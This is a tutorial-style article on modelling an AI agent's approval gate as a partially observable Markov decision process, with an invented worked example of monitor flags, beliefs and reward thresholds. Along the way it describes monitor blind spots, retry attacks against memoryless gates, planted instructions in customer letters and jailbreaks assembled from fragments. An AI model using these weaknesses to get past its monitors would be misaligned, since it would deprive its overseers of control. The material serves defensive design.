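# Partially observable Markov decision processes for monitoring and intervention

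## What a POMDP is and why a monitor's decisions need one

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which the decision maker cannot see the fact that matters most and has to infer it from noisy signals. Operations researchers developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, often for problems in machine maintenance. Computer scientists later applied it to robotics, network security and, most recently, the supervision of software agents. A software agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as sending emails, running commands and buying things.

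Suppose a company lets such an agent answer its customers' letters. Before each action takes effect, a gate has to approve it unchanged, mitigate it by allowing it only in a limited or supervised form (such as sending an email without its attachment), or refuse it. The right choice depends on whether the session is still benign or has turned harmful, for instance because one of the letters contained hidden instructions that now steer the agent. The gate can't observe this directly. It gets only a reading from a monitor, a separate program that checks the proposed action and either raises a flag or doesn't. The monitor sometimes raises false alarms and sometimes misses harm, but the gate still has to decide at every step.

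Researchers have built similar gates. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. The guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) lets each proposed action run, sends it to a human or refuses it.

The numbers throughout come from an invented example. A session is either benign or harmful. At each step, a benign session turns harmful with probability 0.02, and a harmful one stays harmful. The monitor flags 80% of the actions proposed in a harmful session and 10% of those proposed in a benign one.

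### From a Markov chain to a POMDP

The simplest ingredient of a POMDP is a Markov chain, which is a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. In the example, the chain alone is enough to forecast how likely a session is to turn harmful. A session that starts benign has a probability of 0.98 to the power 20, about 67%, of still being benign after twenty steps, so about one in three such sessions turns harmful by then.

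The calculation assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and not on how the system got there. A session that turned harmful one step ago therefore has the same prospects as one that turned harmful fifteen steps ago. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the modeller defines the states. If an attacker needs several steps of preparation before doing any damage, a single "harmful" state is too coarse, and the state should include the stage of preparation.

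*ProbGuard* (2025) shows what a Markov chain can do by itself. The system learns a Markov chain of an agent's behaviour, looks up the agent's current state at each decision, and computes the probability that a given safety property will continue to hold. When that probability drops below a set threshold, the system triggers an intervention. Whoever deploys the framework chooses the intervention, which could be halting the agent, alerting a human or calling a planner. The chain provides no way to compare these options, since it only forecasts the agent's behaviour.

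For that the model needs actions and rewards, which turn the chain into a Markov decision process (MDP). The transition probabilities now depend on the action as well as the state, so there is one table of them for each action; the 0.02 above becomes the figure for approval, and mitigation or refusal may have others. The reward is a number for each pair of state and action. The decision maker's aim is to make the expected total as large as possible:

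R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each later step's reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward of a run that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. A discount factor of 0.95 therefore suits sessions that last twenty steps on average.

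In an MDP, the decision maker sees the state. If a gate could see the state, its decisions would be mostly easy. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) describe the equivalent for a computer network, where the ideal defender keeps the service running until the attacker gets in, and acts then. Their defender sees only alert statistics and login attempts, so the difficulty is telling when the attacker has got in.

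A POMDP is a Markov decision process with a hidden state. The decision maker instead receives an observation whose probability depends on the state and on the action just taken. The complete model has seven parts.

| Part | Meaning | At the gate |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of hidden states | Benign, harmful |
| A | The set of actions | Approve, mitigate, refuse |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | 0.02 from benign to harmful after an approval |
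| O | The set of observations | Flag, quiet |
| Z(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′ | A flag with probability 0.8 if harmful, 0.1 if benign |
| R(s, a) | The expected immediate reward of action a in state s | A gain for approving in a benign session, a much larger loss for approving in a harmful one |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.95 |

Notation varies by author. Hammar and Stadler use O and Z as here, whereas Kaelbling and colleagues write Ω for the set of observations and O for their probabilities. Many authors also list the starting probabilities of the states as a separate part of the POMDP. In the example, a session is benign when it begins, and the chance that it is harmful by the first reading is 0.02.

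*A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) distinguishes POMDPs from problems in which the decision maker must also learn the probabilities. In a POMDP, T, Z and R are all known, and only the current state is uncertain. That is a strong assumption for a gate, because somebody has to estimate how often sessions turn bad and how often the monitor errs.

### History, belief and policy

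At any step, the gate can base its decision only on its history, which consists of the starting probabilities, every action it has taken and every reading it has received. A rule could in principle specify an action for each possible history, but with three actions and two readings there are more than 60 million histories after ten steps, and the number grows sixfold with every further step.

The gate can avoid this problem by tracking a belief, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. With two states, the belief is a single number p, the probability that the session is harmful. The gate uses Bayes' rule to compute the new belief from the old belief, the last action and the latest reading, so it doesn't need to keep the rest of the record.

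The gate can choose its actions from the belief alone without losing any useful information, because of the Markov property. Future events, including the monitor's reports, depend on the past only through the session's current state. The past is therefore useful only as evidence about that state, and the belief already includes all of that evidence. If two sessions reach p = 0.3 by different routes, a given action has the same chances of each future outcome in both. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a sufficient statistic. Treating the belief as the state also turns the POMDP back into an MDP, because the gate has access to the belief.

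The guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the monitor has a blind spot for one programming language and the agent writes in that language all day, the monitor's errors will be correlated. Ten quiet readings will then provide little more evidence than one, and a belief calculated as if they were independent will be far too low.

Two readings are enough to show how much the history matters. In two sessions from the invented example, the gate has approved the first action and the monitor has just flagged the second. p is now 0.17 in the session where the first reading was quiet and 0.60 in the session where it was also a flag. The session with two flags is more than three times as likely to be harmful, although the latest reading is the same in both.

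A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief, which in the example means every p between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues reject acting on the most probable state alone, because a decision maker must also take account of how unsure it is. At p = 0.17 the session is probably benign, but a one-in-six chance of a hijacked agent may be reason enough to hold back the attachment. Uncertainty can also make it worthwhile to find out more. In their example, a robot lost in an office building may do best to stop and read a sign. The model has no special category for such actions, since every action has some effect on both the world and what the decision maker will learn next. At the gate, letting the session continue under supervision brings another reading, while ending it does not. To find the best policy, one weighs each action's immediate reward together with the value of the beliefs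 it may lead to.

### What a classifier with a fixed cut-off leaves out

A much simpler alternative is a gate that blocks every proposed action a classifier scores above a fixed cut-off. In its plain form this rule has no memory, so it treats the sessions at 0.17 and 0.60 alike. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the problem with their robot, which does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same if it acts on its latest observation alone.

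In *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026) model the defence of a document-retrieving AI system as a POMDP. The hidden state includes the intent behind the material passing through the gate, and the gate's only actions are approve, mitigate and refuse. Their formal proposition is that the best policy with access to a belief is never worse than the best policy that sees only the current observation, since a policy with memory can always ignore that memory. It can be strictly better when two histories end in the same observation but imply different probabilities of malice.

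In experiments by Singh and colleagues, removing the gate's memory raised the success rate of attacks that plant instructions in retrieved documents by 26.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that memory helps, but weaker evidence for POMDP arithmetic, because they judged an exact belief impossible to compute for such a large system. Instead, they had GPT-4o, a language model that is now old, keep a running written summary of what seemed suspicious.

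Memory is no longer unique to POMDPs. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* reads the trace of earlier actions, and *MobileGrail* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, passes a compact record of the task from each step to the next. A classifier with such memory can distinguish the two sessions.

It still lacks an account of what the gate's own action changes. In *OSGuard*, an agent whose action is blocked receives an explanation and proposes a revised action from the same state. This helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also gives a hijacked agent another try. If the invented monitor's errors are independent from one try to the next, a memoryless gate that blocks only on a flag has a 67% probability of letting through at least one of five harmful proposals. A gate that keeps a belief has p at 0.93 after three flags in a row, and p is still 0.74 if the fourth proposal draws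 no flag, assuming that a refusal leaves the example's transition probabilities unchanged. Singh and colleagues work out the opposite extreme from independent errors, in which one memoryless detector checks the same malicious item at several checkpoints and cannot tell the views apart. It gives the same result every time, so the extra checkpoints add nothing.

Blocking an action has consequences too. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) also model agent safety as a POMDP in *From Refusal to Recovery*, and they object to guardrails that can only flag and block. Their example is a self-driving car heading for an obstacle at speed, where an agent that refuses to steer causes the crash. Few office agents are in that position, but a half-finished transfer or database migration can be worse than either a finished one or none. A POMDP can represent these consequences in its transition probabilities,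 whereas a classifier's score for the proposed action reflects them only if someone built them into the training labels.

Labels also tend to hide judgements about how bad each kind of error is. *SAFETY SENTRY* fine-tunes its guard on examples labelled with the decision the guard ought to make, so the trade-off between a needless interruption and a missed harm is implicit in thousands of individual judgements. In a POMDP, the reward function R makes this trade-off explicit, so anyone can read it and dispute it. Singh and colleagues, for instance, subtract a fixed penalty for each safety violation from the usefulness of the system's work. If the company later lets its agent issue refunds as well as answer letters, the modeller changes a few numbers and recomputes the policy.

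The simple rule, a cut-off on the current score, would be the best policy if every proposed action came from a fresh session, or if the hidden state were drawn anew at each step regardless of what the gate did. In either case, past observations would carry no information about the current state, and the gate's choice would not affect later steps. The cut-off would depend on the losses from each possible outcome, and setting it would not require transition probabilities. The reason to use a POMDP is that harm can persist from step to step and interventions can change its course.

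### Origins in machine inspection

The usual citation for the origin of the model is Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which followed a technical paper he wrote in 1964 for IBM's Nordic Laboratory under almost the same title. In his history of the model, Monahan also credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Striebel with proving, for a wide class of problems, that the belief is sufficient. He adds that Aoki was working along the same lines as Åström at about the same time.

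Much of the early work on POMDPs concerned a machine whose wear is hidden from its operator. *Machine Replacement*, a worked version of the problem, has a machine with two parts, each of which breaks with probability 10% in every production cycle. Each broken part spoils the product half the time, and a good product earns 1. The operator can manufacture without examining the product, manufacture and examine it for 0.25, stop the line to inspect the parts for 0.5 and replace each broken one for 1, or replace both parts without inspection for 2. A spoiled product proves that at least one part is broken, but a good one proves little, since a machine with both parts broken still makes a good product one time in four. Choosing between the two kinds of repair is easy. Stopping to inspect costs 0.5 plus the expected number of broken parts, so replacing both without inspection is cheaper only when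 that number exceeds 1.5. Deciding whether to stop at all is harder, because it depends on everything the operator has seen so far and on how long the machine must keep running. The gate's problem has the same structure, with the session in place of the machine, the monitor's reading in place of the product, and approval in place of letting the line run. It differs in that the operator has to pay for each examination, while the gate in the invented example gets its readings free, and in that nothing in the machine tries to hide a fault.

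Monahan reports a surprising result by Ross for a two-state machine whose condition is hidden unless the operator inspects it, which reveals it fully. As the probability of a fault rises, the best action may change from doing nothing to inspecting, then back to doing nothing, and finally to repairing. Hughes then applied Ross's model to company audits. The hidden state is how effective a firm's internal controls are, and the choices are to do nothing, audit, or restore the controls. Of the early applications in Monahan's survey, this is probably the closest to a gate.

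Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) gave a method for computing the best policy when a finite number of decisions remain, using machine maintenance as its example. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought the model from operations research into artificial intelligence two decades later with *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). They presented it as a formal basis for planning problems that already interested AI researchers, found the existing algorithms highly inefficient, and offered a faster one. Their 1998 paper explained the theory at length for AI researchers, replacing the machine example with the robot in the office building.

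## Choosing the hidden states, the observations and the order of events

The first step in building a POMDP is to settle whose decisions it describes. This is easy to get wrong with software agents, because the POMDPs in the literature on them usually describe the agent's own decisions, whereas a POMDP for a gate has to describe the gate's decisions about the agent.

### The agent's process and the gate's process

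The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives the usual version, in which the agent is the decision maker and the state of its environment is hidden. What is hidden depends on the agent's job. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, considers an agent that manages investments and must infer the state of the economy from market data. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the agent cannot see what the user wants, which may change from one message to the next.

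In the gate's POMDP, the agent is part of what is hidden. For the company whose agent answers customers' letters, the two processes look like this:

| | The agent's POMDP | The gate's POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | What the customer wants and what the company's systems contain | Whether the session has turned harmful |
| Actions | Send an email, look up an order | Approve, mitigate, refuse |
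| Observations | Letters, search results, error messages | A flag from the monitor, or none |
| Reward | A finished task | Useful work let through, less the cost of harm |

An agent's email is an action in the agent's decision process and an observation in the gate's. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, distinguish these roles in their notation. The monitored system receives an input xₜ and produces an action aₜ. The regulator observes the pair (xₜ, aₜ) and then chooses its own action, cₜ.

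Confusing the processes leads to the wrong probability. If a gate relied on the agent's confidence that an email was correct, it could approve an email from a hijacked agent, which might be quite confident that the attacker's address was the right one. The gate needs a belief about the agent, such as the probability that it has been hijacked, rather than the agent's own belief about the world.

The gate's transition probabilities account for how the agent chooses its actions. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, show how this works for an industrial plant, where an attacker tries to get from the office network through three control-room computers to two water tanks. The defender's hidden state includes how far the attacker has got on each computer and what the attacker did last. Because the attacker follows a fixed strategy, the next move depends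 only on the state, and the defender can model the attacker much as an operator models wear in a machine. A gate that models an agent this way assumes the agent won't change its strategy in response to the gate.

### Four candidates for the hidden state

In principle, a variable belongs in the state if it affects the next state, the next reading or the reward of some action, even when the rest of the state is known. Far too many variables meet this test, so the modeller has to choose among them. For a gate, the obvious candidates are the user's intent, a lasting fault in the agent, the hazard of the proposed action, and how close the session is to an irreversible outcome.

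Intent is a suitable hidden state for attacks that unfold over several messages, none of which looks bad by itself. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that carries a memory of the user's intent from turn to turn. They used 210 conversations in which users tried over several turns to get round a model's safety rules, and 800 benign ones. The detector reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.84, against 0.67 for two leading open guard models. The margin may be smaller elsewhere, because the detector's developers ran the test and part of the test set came from the same collections as the training data. Intent can also be described in more detail than good or bad. In *Robust Critics* (2026), a language model drafts several guesses, in words, about what its conversation partner wants, and uses them to shape its reply.

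In a recurrent neural network such as the one in DeepContext, "hidden state" means the network's memory. The network computes this memory from past messages, so it corresponds to the belief in a POMDP, not the hidden state.

Intent is a poor choice when the danger comes from a planted instruction and not from the user.

A lasting fault in the agent is the closest analogue to a worn machine part. Suppose, in a variation on the invented example, that a model update makes the agent easier to hijack and raises the probability that a session turns harmful from 0.02 to 0.05 per step. About 64% of sessions would then turn harmful within twenty steps, up from 33%. A gate that starts every session from the same belief would never detect the change. If the fault is a hidden state that carries over between sessions, evidence from many customers accumulates, and the company can withdraw the update instead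 of refusing emails one at a time.

The hazard of a single action can be checked afterwards. *MobileGrail* presents 32 purpose-built phone apps that record what every action changes, and it labels an action unsafe only if its recorded effect violates the user's authorisation or a safety policy. But the hazard of a single action doesn't persist, and if it were the whole hidden state, the gate could go back to a fixed cut-off. The hazard also depends on more than the action itself, including what the user has authorised. One test used 35 pairs of identical actions, with one action in each pair authorised by the user and the other not. MobileGrail judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with its full record of the task, and in 7 without the part about what the user had authorised.

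Closeness to a bad outcome shows how much time the gate has left to act. *ProbGuard*, for example, estimates that a slow-moving car making a difficult left turn has a 47% risk of collision if no vehicle with priority is ahead and a 57% risk if there is one. But honest sessions also get close to irreversible acts. Every authorised refund is at some point one step away from a payment that the company can't recall. So closeness is most useful together with a variable that separates honest sessions from harmful ones.

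### When the state is too coarse

In one of *ProbGuard*'s examples, a household robot puts a pot on the stove and leaves the kitchen on an errand. The safety rule is that it must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the robot returns with probability 0.2 in each minute. When it leaves, the probability that it will still be away after ten minutes is 0.8 to the power 10, or 11%. Once it has been away for nine minutes, that probability rises to 80%.

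A model with a single state for "stove on, robot away" must assign the same probability to both moments, and a model fitted to many such errands would assign 11% throughout. The Markov property fails because what happens next depends on when the robot left as well as on the present state. A monitor using this model that intervenes when the probability of staying safe drops below 0.7 would never act.

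Adding the minutes since departure to the state fixes the model, though it replaces one state with ten. The same monitor now intervenes after five minutes, when the probability of breaking the rule reaches 33%. *ProbGuard*'s own chain for the kitchen records only whether the time limit has passed, so it has the same flaw as the original model. For traffic rules, however, the system keeps a countdown. A rule that a car must move off within ten seconds of a green light requires 101 countdown states, one for each tenth of a second remaining and one for zero, plus an idle state and a violation state. Each of these 103 states can occur with any state of the traffic, so the model may become 103 times as large.

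A clock still adds fairly little computation, because the gate can read it and the belief has to cover only what the gate can't see. The stage of an attack adds more, because it is usually hidden. In the water plant, each computer is at one of five stages: the attacker has not discovered it, has discovered it, has scanned it, has broken in, or has learned from it how to control the tanks. Only at the last stage can the attacker tamper with a tank. Three computers and two tanks already make 500 combinations, and including the attacker's last action raises the number to as many as 7,500. For CAGE-2, a standard test problem in network defence with eleven computers, Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, count about 10³⁹ states, far too many for an exact solution. At the other extreme, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in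 IT Systems* (2025) uses just two states while the game is running, intrusion and no intrusion. The belief is then a single number, but it can't distinguish an attacker who has just arrived from one who is about to reach the target.

A coarse state also produces misleading beliefs. Dixon describes a model whose "inflation shock" state covers both a boom with rising prices and stagflation, although an investor should respond to them differently. In his own case study, the probability of "crisis" stayed high while markets were fairly calm, and he suspects the state had absorbed several other kinds of uncertainty. He points out that better calibration, meaning a closer match between probabilities and actual frequencies, can't repair this. A gate has the same problem if its "harmful" state covers both a hijacked agent and an honest one that has made a mistake, since the two respond differently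 to a refusal.

Sometimes the missing variable is one the gate could record. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe users who assemble prohibited instructions from harmless-looking fragments, and conversations in which many small disclosures add up to a large one. If each fragment is just as likely in an innocent conversation, the gate's belief about the user's intent barely changes. The gate would catch the problem if it kept a list of what the user has already obtained.

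### Slow and fast states in CENTRY

The parts of a hidden state may change at very different speeds. In CENTRY, a framework for supervising an AI system throughout its use, the hidden state has one fast part and three slow parts. The fast part tracks the current interaction between the system and its surroundings, and the slow parts track the risks from the system's data, hardware and model. Each part is a list of numbers with a normal distribution, whose mean is the current estimate and whose spread is the uncertainty. The next value of each part depends on its previous value, the latest interaction and the regulator's latest action.

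After every interaction, the regulator updates its belief about all four parts together. It then condenses each slow part into a risk rating between 0 and 1 and uses the rating to choose an action for that component, such as restricting a dataset, cutting the computing budget or switching to a safer model. Separating the fast part from the slow ones should keep the regulator from treating a single odd exchange as a lasting fault. For the letter-answering company, the fast part would describe the present session, and a slow part would describe whether last month's model update had made every session riskier.

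It is unclear how well the regulator can distinguish the slow parts, since it observes all of them only through the same behaviour. A run of bad emails could come from the data or from the model. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not identify the cause, and propose training the system on past cases whose causes are supported by experiments, audits or incident investigations. They expect to have few such cases at first. The support for CENTRY so far consists of an illustrative example and theorems that hold under stated assumptions.

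CENTRY also differs from a gate in that its regulator responds after the action aₜ has entered the record, so cₜ can influence only what the system does next.

### Choosing the observations

Any signal can serve as an observation if its probability depends on the hidden state. In the water plant, the defender counts the data packets that pass between parts of the network. These counts also vary with normal operation, so the defender can't be sure of the hidden state from a single count. The attacker's last action also affects the counts. Observations in a POMDP may depend only on the state and the decision maker's own last action, so the state has to include the attacker's last action.

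A reading that shows nothing unusual may be only weak evidence of safety. In CAGE-2, a computer that the attacker fully controls may show no sign of activity unless the defender uses a turn to analyse it. CENTRY measures how unexpected each interaction is but bases its interventions on the inferred risks, because unexpected behaviour may be benign and harmful behaviour may look ordinary.

The modeller also has to decide how detailed the readings should be. With two hidden states and a monitor that either raises a flag or doesn't, the modeller has to estimate two probabilities, the chance of a flag in each state. A monitor that reports a score from one to ten would be more informative, but the modeller would have to estimate eighteen probabilities, nine for each state, since the ten must sum to one.

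### Timing and deadlines

The order of events within a step can determine which interventions still work. In each step of CAGE-2, the defender moves first, the attacker moves second and the reading comes last. Removing the attacker's malware works only while the attacker has an ordinary user's rights. If the attacker gains those rights in one step and full control in the next, the defender has only one turn to remove the malware. After that, the defender has to restore the whole machine and restart its services.

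In the water plant, by contrast, both sides move at once and their actions take effect immediately, so resetting a computer defeats an attack on it in the same step. Le and Stadler list this as a simplification, since real actions take different lengths of time and often have delayed effects. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* allows for some delay by having a defensive action stop the intrusion only with a certain probability at each step, because the defence may not take full effect until the attacker reaches a particular stage.

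For a gate, the most important timing question is whether the reading arrives before the proposed action takes effect, because a later reading can't prevent the harm and can only inform the next decision. MobileGrail judges each action before the phone carries it out and treats the unsafe action as a deadline for blocking.

In the developers' example, a user asks an agent to send $30 to a friend called Daniel. At step 2 the agent finds Daniel's number in a chat, but at step 6 it selects a recipient with a different number. It enters the amount at step 7 and taps "Send" at step 8, which only opens a confirmation screen. At step 9 it taps "Confirm", which sends the money. Only step 9 counts as unsafe, but the wrong number already justifies a block at step 6, so the guardrail may block from step 6 onwards and must do so by step 9. The deadline is the violation itself, even if someone could reverse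 it later, so deleting a photo without permission is unsafe even though the photo is still in the bin.

A guardrail can't always identify the deadline for blocking an unsafe action. In Dropbox, "Delete link" opens a confirmation screen, but "Share" takes effect immediately once the agent has picked a recipient. A guardrail that waits for a confirmation screen may act too late. Training neither rewards nor penalizes MobileGrail for blocking or allowing within the window before the deadline. It loses 1 point for blocking before the window opens and 2 points for letting the unsafe action through.

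The developers tested MobileGrail on 210 unsafe task runs, each paired with a benign run of the same operations. A version with two billion parameters blocked 76.2% of the violations, blocked before the window in 5.2% of cases, and interrupted 15.7% of the benign runs. OS-Sentinel, an earlier guardrail that marks a step as unsafe as soon as risk appears, interrupted 57.1% of the benign runs. This difference supports labelling the violation separately from the decision to block, although the developers made the benchmark with the same tools as the training data. The agent also has to wait for a verdict before each action, which took a median of 4.7 seconds with the fastest version of MobileGrail on a phone.

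*ProbGuard* tries to gain time by predicting violations. With a threshold that caused no false alarms on safe drives, it gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds' warning across seven driving scenarios. The 0.01-second warning is useless because the calculation alone takes about 0.1 seconds. A stricter threshold lengthened that warning to 15 seconds but also set off an alarm on every safe drive.

### The settings of the invented example

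The rest of the invented example uses the following settings.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Benign | The agent is working on the company's task |
| Harmful | Something else is steering the agent, whether a user or a planted instruction |
| Starting belief | p = 0.02 when the first proposal arrives, before the monitor has read it |
| Probability of a flag | 0.8 if harmful, 0.1 if benign |
| Order of events | The gate acts, the session's state may change, the monitor reads the next proposal, and the gate updates p |

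The hidden state is therefore a lasting condition of the session, not the danger of a single email. A hijacked agent may propose several harmless emails before a damaging one, which is one reason the monitor misses a fifth of the proposals in harmful sessions. The model has no stages or countdown, so it can't show how close the damage is. How the gate's actions change the state and how to estimate the probabilities are separate choices.

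The gate takes no action before the first proposal, so the first cycle begins with the monitor's reading. A flag raises p from 0.02 to 0.14, and a quiet reading lowers it to about 0.005. The gate then decides on the first email. If it approves, the session may turn harmful before the agent proposes the second email, and the monitor reads that proposal before the gate decides again. If the monitor flags both emails, the gate makes its first decision at p = 0.14 and its second at p = 0.60.

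Suppose instead that the company's monitor was equally accurate but read each email only after it had been sent. With the same two flags, the gate would decide on the first email at p = 0.02 and on the second at p = 0.16. p would still reach 0.60, but only after the second email had been sent.

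## Defining approve, mitigate and refuse, and setting their rewards

A POMDP defines an action by the reward it earns in each hidden state (R), the probabilities of the next hidden state (T), and the probabilities of the next reading (Z). The action's name doesn't affect the calculations, so two actions with the same entries in R, T and Z are the same action. If "refuse" ends the session in one product but lets the agent try again in another, the two products need different models.

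*MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail framework for single agents and teams of agents, can allow an event, block it, pause it until the user confirms, or choose "reflection", which allows the event and sends the agent feedback so that it can correct its course. Reflection has the same immediate reward as allowing the event. Its benefit comes almost entirely through the next state, in which the agent may behave better. Comparing immediate rewards therefore gives no reason to prefer reflection.

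Rewards are also separate from observations. When the gate approves an email that does damage, the loss counts towards the total reward, but the gate receives no observation of it. If the company hears about damage quickly, say through a customer's complaint, the modeller has to include complaints among the observations.

### Forms of mitigation

Approval is the baseline, under which the session proceeds as it would without a gate. Mitigation covers several interventions that change the session in different ways.

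| Form | Immediate reward | Next hidden state | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the action | Less harm, less usefulness | The agent may still be hijacked | As after approval |
| Restrict permissions | Less harm, less usefulness, now and later | The restriction stays in force | As after approval |
| Run the action in a sandbox | Little harm, delayed usefulness | The agent may still be hijacked | What the action did there |
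| Ask for confirmation | The cost of someone's time | The agent may still be hijacked | The person's answer |

*LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' orders and refunds against formal rules, has two ways to fix a denied call. The agent can correct the call using the guardrail's feedback, or the guardrail can repair it and supply a machine-checked proof. These are different actions in a POMDP because a repaired call can go ahead in the same step, whereas a correction is a new proposal from an agent that may be hijacked.

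Restricting permissions has a lasting effect. If the gate removes the agent's right to attach files, every later approval does less harm and less good. The reward for approving then depends on whether the restriction is in force, so the state needs a variable that records this.

A sandbox is a sealed copy of the system, used mainly to find out what an action does. It suits a command that might delete files, since the gate can inspect the copy afterwards. It is less useful for an email, because the harm depends on who reads it.

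Asking a person also provides information, but its quality may depend on how often the gate asks. *SAFETY SENTRY*, which can send an action to a human, cites long-standing research on alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them with little scrutiny. The modeller can include the reviewer's fatigue in the state, or at least estimate the reviewer's error rate when asked as often as the policy will ask.

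### What happens after a refusal

A refusal stops the proposed action, but the model must also specify what comes next. Suppose the gate refuses at p = 0.60.

If the refusal ends the session and starts a new one, p drops to 0.02 before the next reading, because the old session's condition no longer matters. The company loses any unfinished work. Using 0.02 assumes that the cause of the trouble doesn't return. If the planted instruction is in a customer's letter and the new session opens the same letter, 0.02 is far too low.

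If the refusal pauses the session and leaves its state unchanged, p stays at 0.60. Without a new reading, the gate will refuse at every later step. With the example's rewards, each refusal at this belief loses an average of 0.8 in reward, and the discounted losses total 16. A pause therefore needs something that can end it, such as a person who investigates and reports back.

If the refusal blocks the action and lets the agent retry, the session continues and p rises slightly to 0.61, since a benign session may turn harmful in the meantime. The monitor then reads the revised proposal. *OSGuard* allows at most two retries from the same state and ends the episode if the third proposal also fails. Modelling this requires a count of the retries, which the gate can see. The limit is not enough for a gate without memory, which still lets through at least one of three harmful proposals with probability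 49%, compared with the earlier figure of 67% for five under the same assumptions.

### The example's rewards and transitions

In the invented example, refusing means ending the session and starting a new one. The other settings are equally invented.

| Action | Reward if benign | Reward if harmful | Chance that a benign session is followed by a harmful state | Chance that a harmful session is followed by a harmful state |
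|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −100 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Mitigate | 6 | −20 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | −2 | 0 | 0.02, in a new session | 0.02, in a new session |

An ordinary email is worth 10 to the company. Mitigation means sending the email without its attachment and reminding the agent of its task. This makes the email less useful, but it removes four fifths of the expected harm and brings a hijacked agent back to its task half the time. Refusing an honest agent has a reward of −2, because a customer has to wait. Refusing a hijacked agent has a reward of 0, because it leaves the company as it was.

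The −100 is an average over a hijacked agent's damaging and harmless emails, so it could represent a loss of 500 from one email in five. The monitor is equally accurate after every action, so the three actions differ only in their rewards and transitions. But after a refusal, the next reading is about the new session and provides no evidence about the old one.

If p is now 0.60, the next proposal comes from a harmful session with probability 0.61 after an approval, 0.31 after a mitigation and 0.02 after a refusal. These probabilities don't include the monitor's next reading.

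### The one-step thresholds

The expected immediate reward of each action is the average of its two rewards, weighted by the belief:

Approve: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Mitigate: 6(1 − p) − 20p = 6 − 26p

Refuse: −2(1 − p) + 0p = −2 + 2p

Each action's expected reward is a straight line in p, and the one-step rule is to choose the action with the highest expected reward. Approving and mitigating are equally good when 10 − 110p = 6 − 26p, which gives p = 4/84, or 0.048. Mitigating and refusing are equally good when 6 − 26p = −2 + 2p, which gives p = 8/28, or 0.286. The one-step rule is therefore to approve when p is below 0.048, mitigate when it is between 0.048 and 0.286, and refuse when it is above 0.286.

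| What the gate has seen | p | Approve | Mitigate | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading quiet | 0.005 | **9.5** | 5.9 | −2.0 |
| First reading a flag | 0.14 | −5.4 | **2.4** | −1.7 |
| Two flags, first email approved | 0.60 | −55.9 | −9.6 | **−0.8** |

A gate that follows the one-step rule never reaches the last row, because it mitigates the first flagged email. A second flag then brings p to 0.43, where the gate still refuses.

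The thresholds depend only on differences between rewards. Let u₁ be the usefulness lost in a benign session by mitigating instead of approving, and h₁ the harm avoided in a harmful one. Let u₂ and h₂ be the further usefulness lost and harm avoided by refusing instead of mitigating. In the example, u₁ = 4, h₁ = 80, u₂ = 8 and h₂ = 20. Mitigating beats approving when the expected harm avoided, p × h₁, exceeds the expected usefulness lost, (1 − p) × u₁. The same reasoning applies to refusing and mitigating, so if all four quantities are positive the thresholds are:

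Approve to mitigate: p = u₁ / (u₁ + h₁)

Mitigate to refuse: p = u₂ / (u₂ + h₂)

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change these thresholds, and neither does adding the same amount to the rewards for all three actions in one hidden state. That addition can matter once the gate plans ahead, because its actions affect how often each state occurs. Planning ahead itself also moves the thresholds.

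Mitigation has a range of its own only if the threshold for starting it lies below the threshold for abandoning it, which requires

u₁ / h₁ < u₂ / h₂

Mitigation is worth including only if it gives up less usefulness per unit of harm avoided than the further move to refusal does. In the example the ratios are 0.05 for mitigation and 0.4 for the move to refusal, so the condition holds easily. If mitigation's benign reward fell from 6 to 0.4, both thresholds would meet at 0.107, and below 0.4 the gate would go straight from approving to refusing. Mitigation can be worth having even if it ruins 96% of an email's value, because it still removes most of the harm and avoids the penalty for refusing an honest agent.

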